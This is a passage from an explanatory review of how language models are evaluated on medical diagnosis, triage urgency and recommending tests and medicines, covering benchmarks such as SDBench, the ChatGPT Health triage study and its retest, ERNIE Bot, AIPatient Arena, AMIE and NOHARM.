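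Other results also vary with the model and the test. Liévin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on CRAFT-MD, an older benchmark that presents the same cases in full or as consultations. After the extra training, the model's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.5% on the full cases and from 58.1% to 62.8% in the consultations, so the gap between them shrank only from 23 percentage points to 22.

Unlike MedRoundsQA, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) found that general models did better than doctors, measured by how often their first diagnosis was right. It tested four general models, eight physicians and Doctorina, a commercial system whose maker ran the study, in 150 invented Polish primary-care consultations. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 57.0% of cases, compared with 66.7% for Gemini 3.1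 Pro, 70.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 78.7% for Kimi K3.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because these models are newer than the ones the residents beat and the cases were mostly simple. Reviewers also graded the general models' answers separately from the physicians', which makes the exact margins less certain. Zhang and colleagues had one fixed model diagnose from everyone's transcripts, but Nkansah and colleagues did not, so in their study the models may have asked better questions than the physicians or drawn better conclusions from similar answers.

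## Judging what is wrong and how urgent it is

Once a model has the patient's information, it has to judge what is probably wrong and how soon the patient needs care. Researchers score the two judgments separately. Language models now beat physicians on several tests of diagnosis, but the evidence on their triage advice is less favourable and more disputed.

### Scoring a list of diagnoses

The simplest score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the model's list is correct. Top-k accuracy is the share in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k. If a model puts the correct diagnosis first in 60 of 100 cases and second or third in another 20, its top-1 accuracy is 60% and its top-3 accuracy is 80%. A longer list can only raise the score, so results with different values of k are not comparable. The SymptomAI figures are based on up to five suggestions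 per case, while those from the Polish consultations are based only on the first diagnosis, a much harder standard.

These scores don't reflect how dangerous a missed diagnosis is. If a model listed ulcer, reflux and gallstones for the man with the stomach pain, it would score zero whether he was having a heart attack or had a harmless muscle strain.

Somebody also has to decide whether the model's diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-point scale. A diagnosis scores 5 if it is identical to the reference or more specific, and 4 if it names the right disease but lacks a detail that would hardly change the treatment. It scores 3 if it falls in the right general category but contains an error that would change the tests or the outlook, and 1 if following it would probably harm the patient. Only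 4 and 5 count as correct. On this scale, a diagnosis of "ulcer" from the man's chatbot might score only 3 if it left out the ibuprofen, because he would keep taking the drug that caused the ulcer.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft developed the scale for a test called SDBench. SDBench turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step consultations. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. At every step, a physician or an AI system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

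A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case, reveals only what the participant asks for, and refuses vague requests. If the participant asks for a test result that isn't in the published case, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. In early trials it answered "not available" instead, so participants could tell that they were on the wrong track. Another model then grades the diagnosis on the five-point scale, and a program estimates the cost of the tests from an American hospital price list.

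MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for this test, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. Another picks up to three tests that would best tell these diseases apart. A challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a cost controller suggests cheaper ways to get the same information, and a checker catches contradictions and invalid test names. The panel debates, then chooses its next step.

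字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the research, describes a patient who had been falling for months, bruised easily, and had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. On its own, GPT-5 suggested a possible nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague final explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gums and teeth to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and correctly diagnosed scurvy.

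Microsoft published its latest results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). These are the figures for the journal cases:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference works | 22% | – |
| Physicians with reference works | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
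| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the lead over the physicians comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone is 43 percentage points ahead of the physicians with reference works. The panel adds only four points, but it cuts the cost by about a third.

A second set contains 325 cases from an American emergency department, which are more typical. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 80% of them and the physicians in 47%. An earlier study found a smaller lead in emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

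The physicians in the Microsoft study were generalists working alone. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that in practice specialists or whole teams would handle the journal cases, so 36% is a poor estimate of what a hospital would achieve. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison.

### How these cases differ from a patient

The gatekeeper is a much easier source of information than a patient. It answers in clinical language and never forgets anything or describes symptoms vaguely. Vague wording lowered accuracy in the MAQuE experiments. The gatekeeper also returns scan and biopsy results as soon as the system orders the tests, which a patient typing at home can't do.

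Good questions still matter on SDBench. In one case from the 2025 experiments, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Before ordering any tests, MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked whether he had swallowed hand sanitizer, and it solved the case for $795.

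None of the 304 journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease that isn't there. The emergency set is closer to ordinary practice, but everyone in it had already gone to an emergency department. Most people who ask a chatbot about a headache have not gone to one, and many of them should stay at home.

SDBench also doesn't grade advice on how soon to seek care. Microsoft plans to study that at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where Google has tried its AMIE system with 98 patients. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

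### Committing to a diagnosis too early

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, SIGDIAL 2026) is a dataset designed to measure, turn by turn, whether a model commits to its diagnosis at a sensible moment, which a final score doesn't show. Each case links the patient's complaint, other symptoms and diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary. Before the test, a language model trained on the messages of real chatbot users writes several possible sentences for each fact. During the consultation, a separate program only chooses the sentence that fits the question, so the simulated patient is less able to invent symptoms.

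Chouayfati and colleagues illustrate their measures with a patient who has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. One examiner asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing and loss of vision, all typical of the disease. The other asks about stress, screen time and migraine, and never considers arteritis. The second examiner shows both anchoring (sticking to an early idea and not exploring alternatives) and premature closure (committing to a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence).

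A reliability score gives credit for a correct diagnosis only if the model also asked about enough of the relevant symptoms. This avoids rewarding lucky guesses, which get full credit under a top-1 score. A harm index sorts errors into direct harm, delayed care and faulty instructions. The anchoring measure may need refinement, because it checks whether the questions all point to one disease, and a good examiner's questions also do that. A program would have to determine whether the examiner had already considered migraine and had reason to set it aside in order to distinguish anchoring from good questioning.

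### Counting missed emergencies and needless visits

Evaluations should count under-triage and over-triage separately because their consequences differ. When the chatbot advises only whether to go to an emergency department, sensitivity and specificity describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that the chatbot sends there, and specificity is the share of other cases that it doesn't.

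Suppose 1,000 people, 20 of whom have an emergency, describe their symptoms to a chatbot that detects emergencies with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Told to go now | Not told to go now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 18 | 2 (under-triage) | 20 |
| No emergency | 196 (over-triage) | 784 | 980 |

The chatbot misses two emergencies and sends 214 people to an emergency department, 196 of them needlessly. Only about one in twelve of the people it sends needs to be there. Emergencies are so rare in this group that even a modest error rate among people without one produces far more false alarms than correct referrals, so the low proportion isn't a sign of a bad chatbot.

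If its developer makes the chatbot more cautious, raising sensitivity to 95% and lowering specificity to 70%, it misses one emergency and causes 294 needless visits. The more cautious version therefore catches one more emergency but causes 98 more needless visits. Overall accuracy does not help in choosing between the two versions, because a chatbot that never sent anyone to hospital would be right 98% of the time and miss all 20 emergencies.

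Many tests use more than two levels of urgency. Researchers often report quadratic weighted kappa for these, a version of kappa that penalises an error by the square of the number of levels it is off, so being two levels off counts four times as much as being one level off. But the measure treats errors in both directions alike, so it can't replace separate counts of under-triage and over-triage.

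### The ChatGPT Health study

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports the best-known triage test of a consumer chatbot. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health, its version of ChatGPT for health questions, the month before. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was.

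The cases came in 30 pairs. One version gave symptoms, history and objective data such as vital signs or blood results, and the other left out the data. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to an emergency department now

The researchers ran every case under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether somebody played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance or transport.

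ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It handled textbook cases such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but often failed when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. It also over-triaged about 65% of the non-urgent cases by sending them to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

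epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care when symptoms were played down. An odds ratio of that size would, for example, raise the share of less urgent answers from 10% to about 57%. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect. The researchers also found that the chatbot's message about a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to hurt themselves.

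OpenAI objected that people don't use ChatGPT Health to get a single answer to a written case. The company said the product is meant for conversations in which follow-up questions supply more context (Advisory Board, 2026). The prompt had ruled out such questions by telling the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to pick a level even if it would normally ask for more.

### What changed with the answer format

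Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the 52% figure, which comes from the only four of the 60 cases that had "emergency department now" as their sole correct answer. Two were versions of an asthma attack, and two were versions of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that follows a lack of insulin. Each case was tested under 16 conditions, giving 64 answers. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma.

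Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave all 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the original prompt and three altered versions of it. In two of these versions, they reworded the facts to sound like a patient's own account. When the models answered in free text, two model judges assigned each answer to one of the four levels.

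| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Given the same patient messages, the models under-triaged the emergencies 21% of the time when they picked a letter and 50% of the time when they wrote a free-text answer. The judges put all of the under-triaged free-text answers in level C. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory data, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if the values were high or the patient could not check them. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the judges had to put this advice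 in the same category as an appointment the day after tomorrow.

The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 free-text answers. GPT-5.2 chose it in 4 of 25 letter answers and recommended it in all 25 free-text answers, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. Neither format consistently gives the models better results, so a single under-triage rate is hard to interpret without knowing which format was used.

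A physician who helped write the critique also disagreed with the original answer key. He didn't think an asthma patient who could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler necessarily needed to go to an emergency department. He rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. His view is some evidence against the original key, but that key was based on three physicians' judgments and published guidelines, and the sample was small and deliberately difficult.

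The retest doesn't refute the original findings about ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product, which wasn't available in Australia. They compared the six models with its answers to the unvaried cases, where it under-triaged only one of the four emergencies. That comparison makes it look better than it was, because for asthma without objective data it recommended waiting in 15 of the 16 conditions, all but the unvaried case. The retest also left out the versions in which somebody plays down the symptoms, so it didn't test the largest effect in the original study.

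Banning questions made the test unfair, but OpenAI's objection has limited force. Most health conversations in the logs end after one reply, and a patient who leaves then never gets the follow-up question. In the retest, 60% of free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. Conditional advice of this kind is safe if the patient can check and does. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one that lets the model ask questions and gives it scripted answers before anyone scores its advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which also covers the Oxford trial with members of the public, Ranji considers real-world triage the decisive test and thinks clinicians still have the advantage there.

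### Why a good diagnosis can come with poor triage advice

Diagnosis aims to find the most likely explanation for a patient's symptoms, whereas triage depends heavily on the worst explanation that remains plausible. A model that learns to rank the correct disease first doesn't automatically learn how likely a dangerous illness must be before the patient needs urgent care.

Even a certain diagnosis doesn't determine how urgent a case is. A patient with asthma may need a new prescription or an ambulance, depending on how they are breathing now. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues prompted models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed to be seen, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the 60 cases, up from 81.7% with the original prompt. This was a single run, but it suggests that models had learned some of what the task required and weren't applying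 it.

Models also underuse the ends of the scale. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models on emergency department cases with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, assigned level 1 to 1.6% of patients, when 16.8% belonged there. It put 78% of the true level 1 cases in level 2. A nurse would still treat these patients as urgent, so the mistake is less serious than sending them home, but delay is most dangerous for them.

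Models don't necessarily judge urgency better when they see more of a conversation. Kanhere and Narasimhan (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage*, had six models judge urgency at five points in conversations between nurses and patients. The best model's weighted kappa was 0.295, compared with 0.887 to 0.929 for three clinicians. The models picked out relevant facts from later turns, but they assigned a lower probability to the correct urgency level as the conversation went on. A language model had written 425 of the 475 conversations, so the size of the gap may differ in real ones. The models also only read the conversations and could not ask questions.

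A patient's wording can also change a model's advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with ten physicians on judging whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians, at 91.7% against 90.5%. When the researchers made the patients' language more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

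Some rewrites may have changed medically relevant details, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o's score still fell by an average of 3.6 points across all types of rewriting, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, which fits the high over-triage rate in the ChatGPT Health study.

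### How much over-triage is acceptable

A simple calculation shows how the balance depends on the consequences. Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency, and suppose that missing one does R times as much harm as a needless visit. Sending the patient to hospital is the better choice when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1 / (1 + R)

The threshold is about 2% if a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, and about 9% if it is only 10 times as bad. The man in the example, with a 2% chance of a bleeding stomach, would be at the first threshold and well below the second.

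R differs from place to place. A needless visit may take up an evening for somebody who lives near a hospital and has good insurance, but it can mean a day's travel and the loss of a week's wages for somebody in a village without a doctor. A chatbot that sends every doubtful case to hospital could therefore do real damage in the village. Missing an emergency is also more harmful there, because help is further away when the patient gets worse. The right threshold could therefore be higher or lower than in a city.

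In a hospital waiting room, triage mostly determines who is seen first. Moving a patient up without good reason makes somebody else wait longer, but a nurse can reassess a patient whose condition changes, a check that a chatbot user at home doesn't have. Emergencies are also more common in the waiting room than among people at home, so the same error rates give a very different result. If 200 of 1,000 waiting patients had an emergency, the chatbot with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would miss 20 emergencies and raise 160 false alarms, so more than half of its urgent warnings would be correct.

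Developers could set the threshold better if they knew how often their chatbots gave wrong advice, but only needless visits are easy to notice. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that a person whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured may never connect a later diagnosis with that conversation. The doctor who makes the diagnosis usually has no record of the conversation.

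## Recommending examinations and medicines

After a chatbot suggests what is wrong and how soon the patient needs care, the patient will usually want to know which tests to have and which medicines to take. A chatbot can err by recommending something the patient doesn't need (overuse) or by leaving out something they do (omission). Models make both errors, often in the same reply, so a study that counts only one can be very misleading.

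### What makes a test worth having

A test is worth having if at least one possible result would change what the patient or the doctor does next. For the man with the stomach pain, a reviewer might judge a chatbot's advice on tests like this:

| Verdict | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Breath test for *Helicobacter pylori* | A positive result means he needs antibiotics |
| Useless | Brain scan | No result would change the treatment of his stomach |
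| Omitted | Blood count | It could reveal slow bleeding that he hasn't noticed |
| Wrongly timed | Breath test after two weeks of omeprazole | The drug can hide the infection |
| Too costly | CT scan of the abdomen as the first test | A cheap breath test checks for a likelier cause |

An unneeded test can do harm even if it only requires a blood sample, because a false alarm often leads to more tests. If each of ten tests gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people and the errors are independent, a healthy person who has all ten faces a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

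Two separate figures keep overuse and omission apart:

overuse = unneeded items recommended / all items recommended

omission = needed items left out / all needed items

If the man needs three tests and a chatbot recommends six, including two of those three, its overuse is 4/6 (67%) and its omission is 1/3 (33%). A chatbot that recommends only the breath test has no overuse but 67% omission. Their F1 scores are 0.44 and 0.50, so F1 hardly distinguishes recommending too many tests from recommending too few.

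### What makes a medicine right for a patient

A reviewer first checks the indication (the medical reason for taking the drug), then the dose and duration. The drug must also suit the patient, who may already take something that interacts with it or have a condition that rules it out. Allergies, pregnancy and kidney function need separate questions, because patients may not see how they relate to their complaint. When the kidneys work poorly, for example, many drugs leave the body slowly, and normal doses can build up to a harmful level.

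*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes MR-Bench, which uses real patients' records to test models on choosing medicines and procedures. The models must check each option against clinical guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has had a tight pain in his chest for twenty minutes. The chatbot asks whether the pain spreads to his arm and whether he smokes, but not whether a painkiller has ever made him ill. His symptoms suggest a heart attack, so the chatbot tells him to call an ambulance and chew an aspirin while he waits. This is standard advice, because aspirin makes the blood less likely to clot. But two years ago, ibuprofen gave him an asthma attack that put him in hospital, and aspirin can do the same to people with this kind of asthma.

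The chatbot was right about the likely cause, the urgency and the usual drug, but the patient has asthma, and the aspirin it recommended could stop him breathing. Asking about asthma would have changed only the advice about aspirin. A test would catch this mistake only if its case file included the asthma and its scoring rules covered aspirin.

### The ERNIE Bot experiment

In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested the free version of Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot 3.5 between December 2023 and April 2024. The simulated patients were two actors, one playing a patient with asthma and the other a patient with unstable angina, a chest pain that comes on even at rest and can precede a heart attack.

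The actors varied six details about the patient: gender, age (55 or 65), urban or rural registration, urban or rural home, household wealth and type of health insurance. This gave 64 combinations. They presented each combination three times for each disease, in a new chat every time, for 384 consultations. At the end of each consultation, they asked for a diagnosis and for medicines.

For comparison, patient actors presented the same two diseases to primary care physicians in Luohe, a mid-sized Chinese city, and to two other chatbots in 2025.

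| | ERNIE Bot | Physicians | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 384 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Essential questions and tests covered | 20.3% | 37.1% | 53.3% | 64.6% |
| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 25.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one correct medicine | 94.3% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 91.9% | 35.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate medicine | 57.8% | 20.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
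| Medicines per consultation | 4.1 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

ERNIE Bot recommended an unnecessary test in nine out of ten consultations, but covered only a fifth of the questions and tests that Si and colleagues considered essential. For asthma, it covered 5%.

The 94.3% score for medicines is less impressive than it looks, because a list counted as correct if it included any guideline drug, so a chatbot that named four medicines had four chances to be right. When Si and colleagues counted only the first answer, ERNIE Bot's score fell to 86.2% for medicines and 55.5% for diagnosis.

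One published conversation shows how a chatbot can get credit for the medicine after a wrong diagnosis. A 55-year-old man described wheezing and a dry cough that got worse at night. He had asthma, but ERNIE Bot diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition often caused by smoking or polluted air. It recommended drugs that open the airways. These help in both diseases, so they count as correct. Under "anti-inflammatory drugs", it offered either steroids or painkillers such as ibuprofen. These painkillers can set off an attack in some people with asthma, but ERNIE Bot never asked whether he had reacted to one.

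The actor was partly to blame for the wrong diagnosis. He told ERNIE Bot that he had no allergies, although the asthma script includes years of allergic rhinitis, an inflammation of the nose that often accompanies asthma.

### Were the physicians more careful?

Si and colleagues report that the chatbots and physicians recommended very similar proportions of unnecessary tests and medicines. The data in their appendix support this only for medicines. On average, 25% of the medicines in an ERNIE Bot consultation were inappropriate, compared with 18% for the physicians. For tests, the figures were 44% and 15%.

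The physicians prescribed few inappropriate medicines mainly because they prescribed so little, only about 26 medicines in 40 visits. They prescribed a correct medicine in 4 of the 40 visits and an inappropriate one in 8, so their low rate of inappropriate medicines doesn't show that they chose well. Prescribing so little may sometimes have been right. The answer key lists referral as a correct response to angina, but a physician who sent the patient straight to hospital without a prescription would apparently get no credit for medicines.

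The comparison may also exaggerate the chatbots' overuse. The actors asked ERNIE Bot directly for medicines, which made it more likely to list several. The standard for tests was also strict. In the published angina conversation, ERNIE Bot recommended an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, and an ultrasound of the heart. Only the electrocardiogram is on the checklist, so the ultrasound probably counted as unnecessary, although doctors commonly use it to see how well the heart is pumping.

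### Richer patients got more of everything

Patients with the same disease gave the same account of their symptoms, so their wealth should not have affected the treatment they needed. Yet ERNIE Bot recommended an average of 4.45 medicines for patients who said they were well off and 3.73 for those who said they were poor. It also recommended slightly more tests for the richer patients (3.26 against 2.93), but did not diagnose them more accurately. Recommending fewer medicines might be considerate towards patients who are short of money, but if those medicines were enough, the richer patients didn't need the extra ones.

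Patients with the more generous insurance for urban employees also got slightly more medicines, an average of 4.28 compared with 3.90. ERNIE Bot diagnosed 82.3% of the 65-year-olds correctly and 72.4% of the 55-year-olds, perhaps because age makes a chronic disease more likely. Gender, registration and place of residence made no measurable difference.

These rates can't be applied to current models, because all three chatbots are now old and two diseases are a narrow basis for judging any chatbot. The experiment is still useful because it counted correct and inappropriate advice separately in the same consultations.

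### Why plans are harder than diagnoses

In newer tests, too, models are better at diagnosis than at deciding what to do next. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) introduced MedR-Bench, a set of 1,453 published case reports, 656 of them about rare diseases, and tested five models on it, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The models got more than 85% of diagnoses right when they had enough test results, but did worse at recommending examinations and planning treatment.

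Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks themselves. A model often has the decisive result when it makes a diagnosis, but it has to choose tests earlier, with less information. A case usually has one correct diagnosis but may have several reasonable sets of tests or treatments. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, MedR-Bench takes its reference treatments from the case reports and uses a model judge to help score answers. A sensible plan can therefore lose marks for differing from what one team of doctors did, as happens with replies on MedDG.

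### AIPatient Arena

*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on simulated patients built from the records of 437 people who had been in intensive care in Boston. The model asks one question at a time for up to 15 turns, then gives a diagnosis and prescribes medicines, with reasons. The benchmark grades prescriptions but not recommended tests.

GPT-5 acts as the judge. Every prescription starts with 5 points and loses some for each error, up to 1 point for each kind:

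| Error | Deduction |
|---|---|
| The medicine is unsafe for this patient | 0.5 |
| The medicine has no clear connection with the diagnosis | 0.5 |
| The medicine is not in the patient's record and is not a reasonable alternative | 0.3 |
| An important medicine is missing | 0.3 |
| The reason for a medicine is wrong or missing | 0.3 |

In the published example, a 71-year-old man has chest pain and trouble breathing. The model recommended two heart drugs that were not among the reference medicines and omitted the antibiotic ceftriaxone, which was on the reference list. Three deductions of 0.3 brought its score to 4.1. If it had matched the record except for one extra drug that could kill him, the safety deduction would have left it with 4.5. Ranking models by these scores is therefore a poor way to find the one least likely to do serious harm.

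The models scored between 3.13 and 3.78 for medicines. Niu and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for how closely each prescription matched the record, but a high F1 did not reliably indicate safe prescribing. MedGemma had the second-highest F1 but recommended at least one unsafe medicine in 39% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-5, which had a lower F1.

Niu and colleagues checked whether poor questioning explained the weak prescriptions by looking separately at 190 consultations in which the model had gathered enough facts to support a correct diagnosis. Diagnosis scores were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher in this group, but medicine scores barely changed. The researchers suggest that prescribing also depends on skills such as recognising contraindications.

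A simpler possibility is that a conversation can contain enough facts for a diagnosis but lack the ones needed to choose a safe drug. In the example above, none of the model's questions covered allergies, so it could have diagnosed the man's chest infection correctly and still recommended penicillin, which makes his throat swell. Across the models, 62% to 95% of consultations left out the patient's medical history.

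Two features of the test push models towards long or mismatched prescriptions. The instructions tell the model to treat every relevant problem, which encourages it to add medicines. They also set the consultation in an outpatient clinic, although the reference medicines come from the records of intensive care patients. A doctor in a clinic might rightly send someone that ill to hospital instead of writing a prescription.

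### AMIE over three visits

The most favourable result comes from Google's AMIE, a research system for medical conversations. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) compared it with 21 primary care physicians in India and Canada. Patient actors played 100 scenarios, each with three visits by text chat. At the second and third visits, they reported new symptoms, test results and how the treatment had worked. The same actor played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician.

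AMIE has two parts. One talks to the patient, and the other searches a library of 627 clinical guidelines, reads about six of them in full, drafts four treatment plans and merges them into one plan with references. The physicians could consult the same library. Specialists then rated the conversations and plans without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had produced them.

| Specialists' rating | Visit | AMIE | Physicians |
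|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 1 | 88% | 74% |
| Treatments precise enough | 1 | 94% | 67% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 1 | 89% | 75% |
| Treatments appropriate | 2 | 85% | 71% |
| No inappropriate examinations | 2 | 79% | 83% |
| No inappropriate examinations | 3 | 83% | 86% |

AMIE outperformed the physicians most in precision, which means naming the drug, its dose and how long to take it instead of writing "prescribe an antibiotic". Precise advice is easier to follow, even when it is wrong. AMIE was no better than the physicians at avoiding unnecessary tests. It recommended an inappropriate examination in about a fifth of second visits, slightly more often than they did, though the difference could be due to chance.

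Palepu and colleagues also wrote RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, which pharmacists revised and rated for difficulty. On the harder questions, access to official drug information raised AMIE's score from 50.6% to 57.9% and the physicians' from 41.5% to 47.8%. On the easier ones, it raised AMIE's score from 52.8% to 73.8% and the physicians' from 46.5% to 67.4%.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model underlying AMIE, drafted these questions. Palepu and colleagues kept only those it answered correctly with the drug information but not without it. This selection makes the test harder for AMIE when it answers from memory, but probably easier when it can look up the information.

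### What the referees objected to

In June 2026, *Nature* published the final version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026). Its main conclusion is still that AMIE's plans were at least as good as the physicians'. The journal also released the referees' reports in a *Peer Review File*.

One referee, a physician, read some of the conversations and questioned the doctors' standard. In a case of rheumatoid arthritis, the doctor jumped to a conclusion without asking anything more, and other physicians to whom the referee showed the conversation were also concerned. The referee thought the doctor in a second scenario behaved much more normally. A weak comparison group would make AMIE look better than it is.

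Another referee asked whether British guidelines were a fair standard for physicians from India and Canada. A doctor who follows sound local practice could lose marks for departing from those guidelines, while AMIE retrieves them and builds its plan around them. The same referee pointed out that, without tests of AMIE's separate parts, it is very hard to tell how much of its performance comes from the underlying model and how much from Google's additions, such as the two-part design and the extra training.

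The scenarios also had definite answers, which many real cases lack. *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026) reports that Google has launched a nationwide study of AI in real-world virtual care.

### NOHARM and the danger of leaving things out

A safety score that counts only dangerous recommendations, like the one in MedConsultBench, favours a model that recommends nothing. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by also scoring the harm of omissions.

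The NOHARM benchmark contains 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, eight language models proposed good and bad actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Physicians merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 actions, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. The doctor should take any action that scores 7 or more, so leaving it out is an error. Taking an action that scores 3 or less is also an error, and actions that score from 4 to 6 are classed as uncertain.

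An error is more severe the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. Missing an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error, but only if all three physicians agree. Severe errors have a weight of 24, moderate ones 8 and mild ones 1. Suppose a patient needs one action with a weight of 24, two with a weight of 8 and four with a weight of 1, for a total of 44. A model that misses only the action with a weight of 24 recommends six of the seven, but its weighted recall is 20/44, or 45%.

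The revised version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical search tools, which look up medical literature before they answer. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any of these systems, so a very cautious chatbot is not necessarily safe.

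The models still made some bad recommendations. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and involving her cancer specialist and an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

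NOHARM probably overstates how much the models leave out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may omit because the reply is meant for a doctor. A doctor who reads "start the antibiotic" will probably know to tell the patient when to come back, but a patient who gets the same reply from a chatbot may not know when to return.

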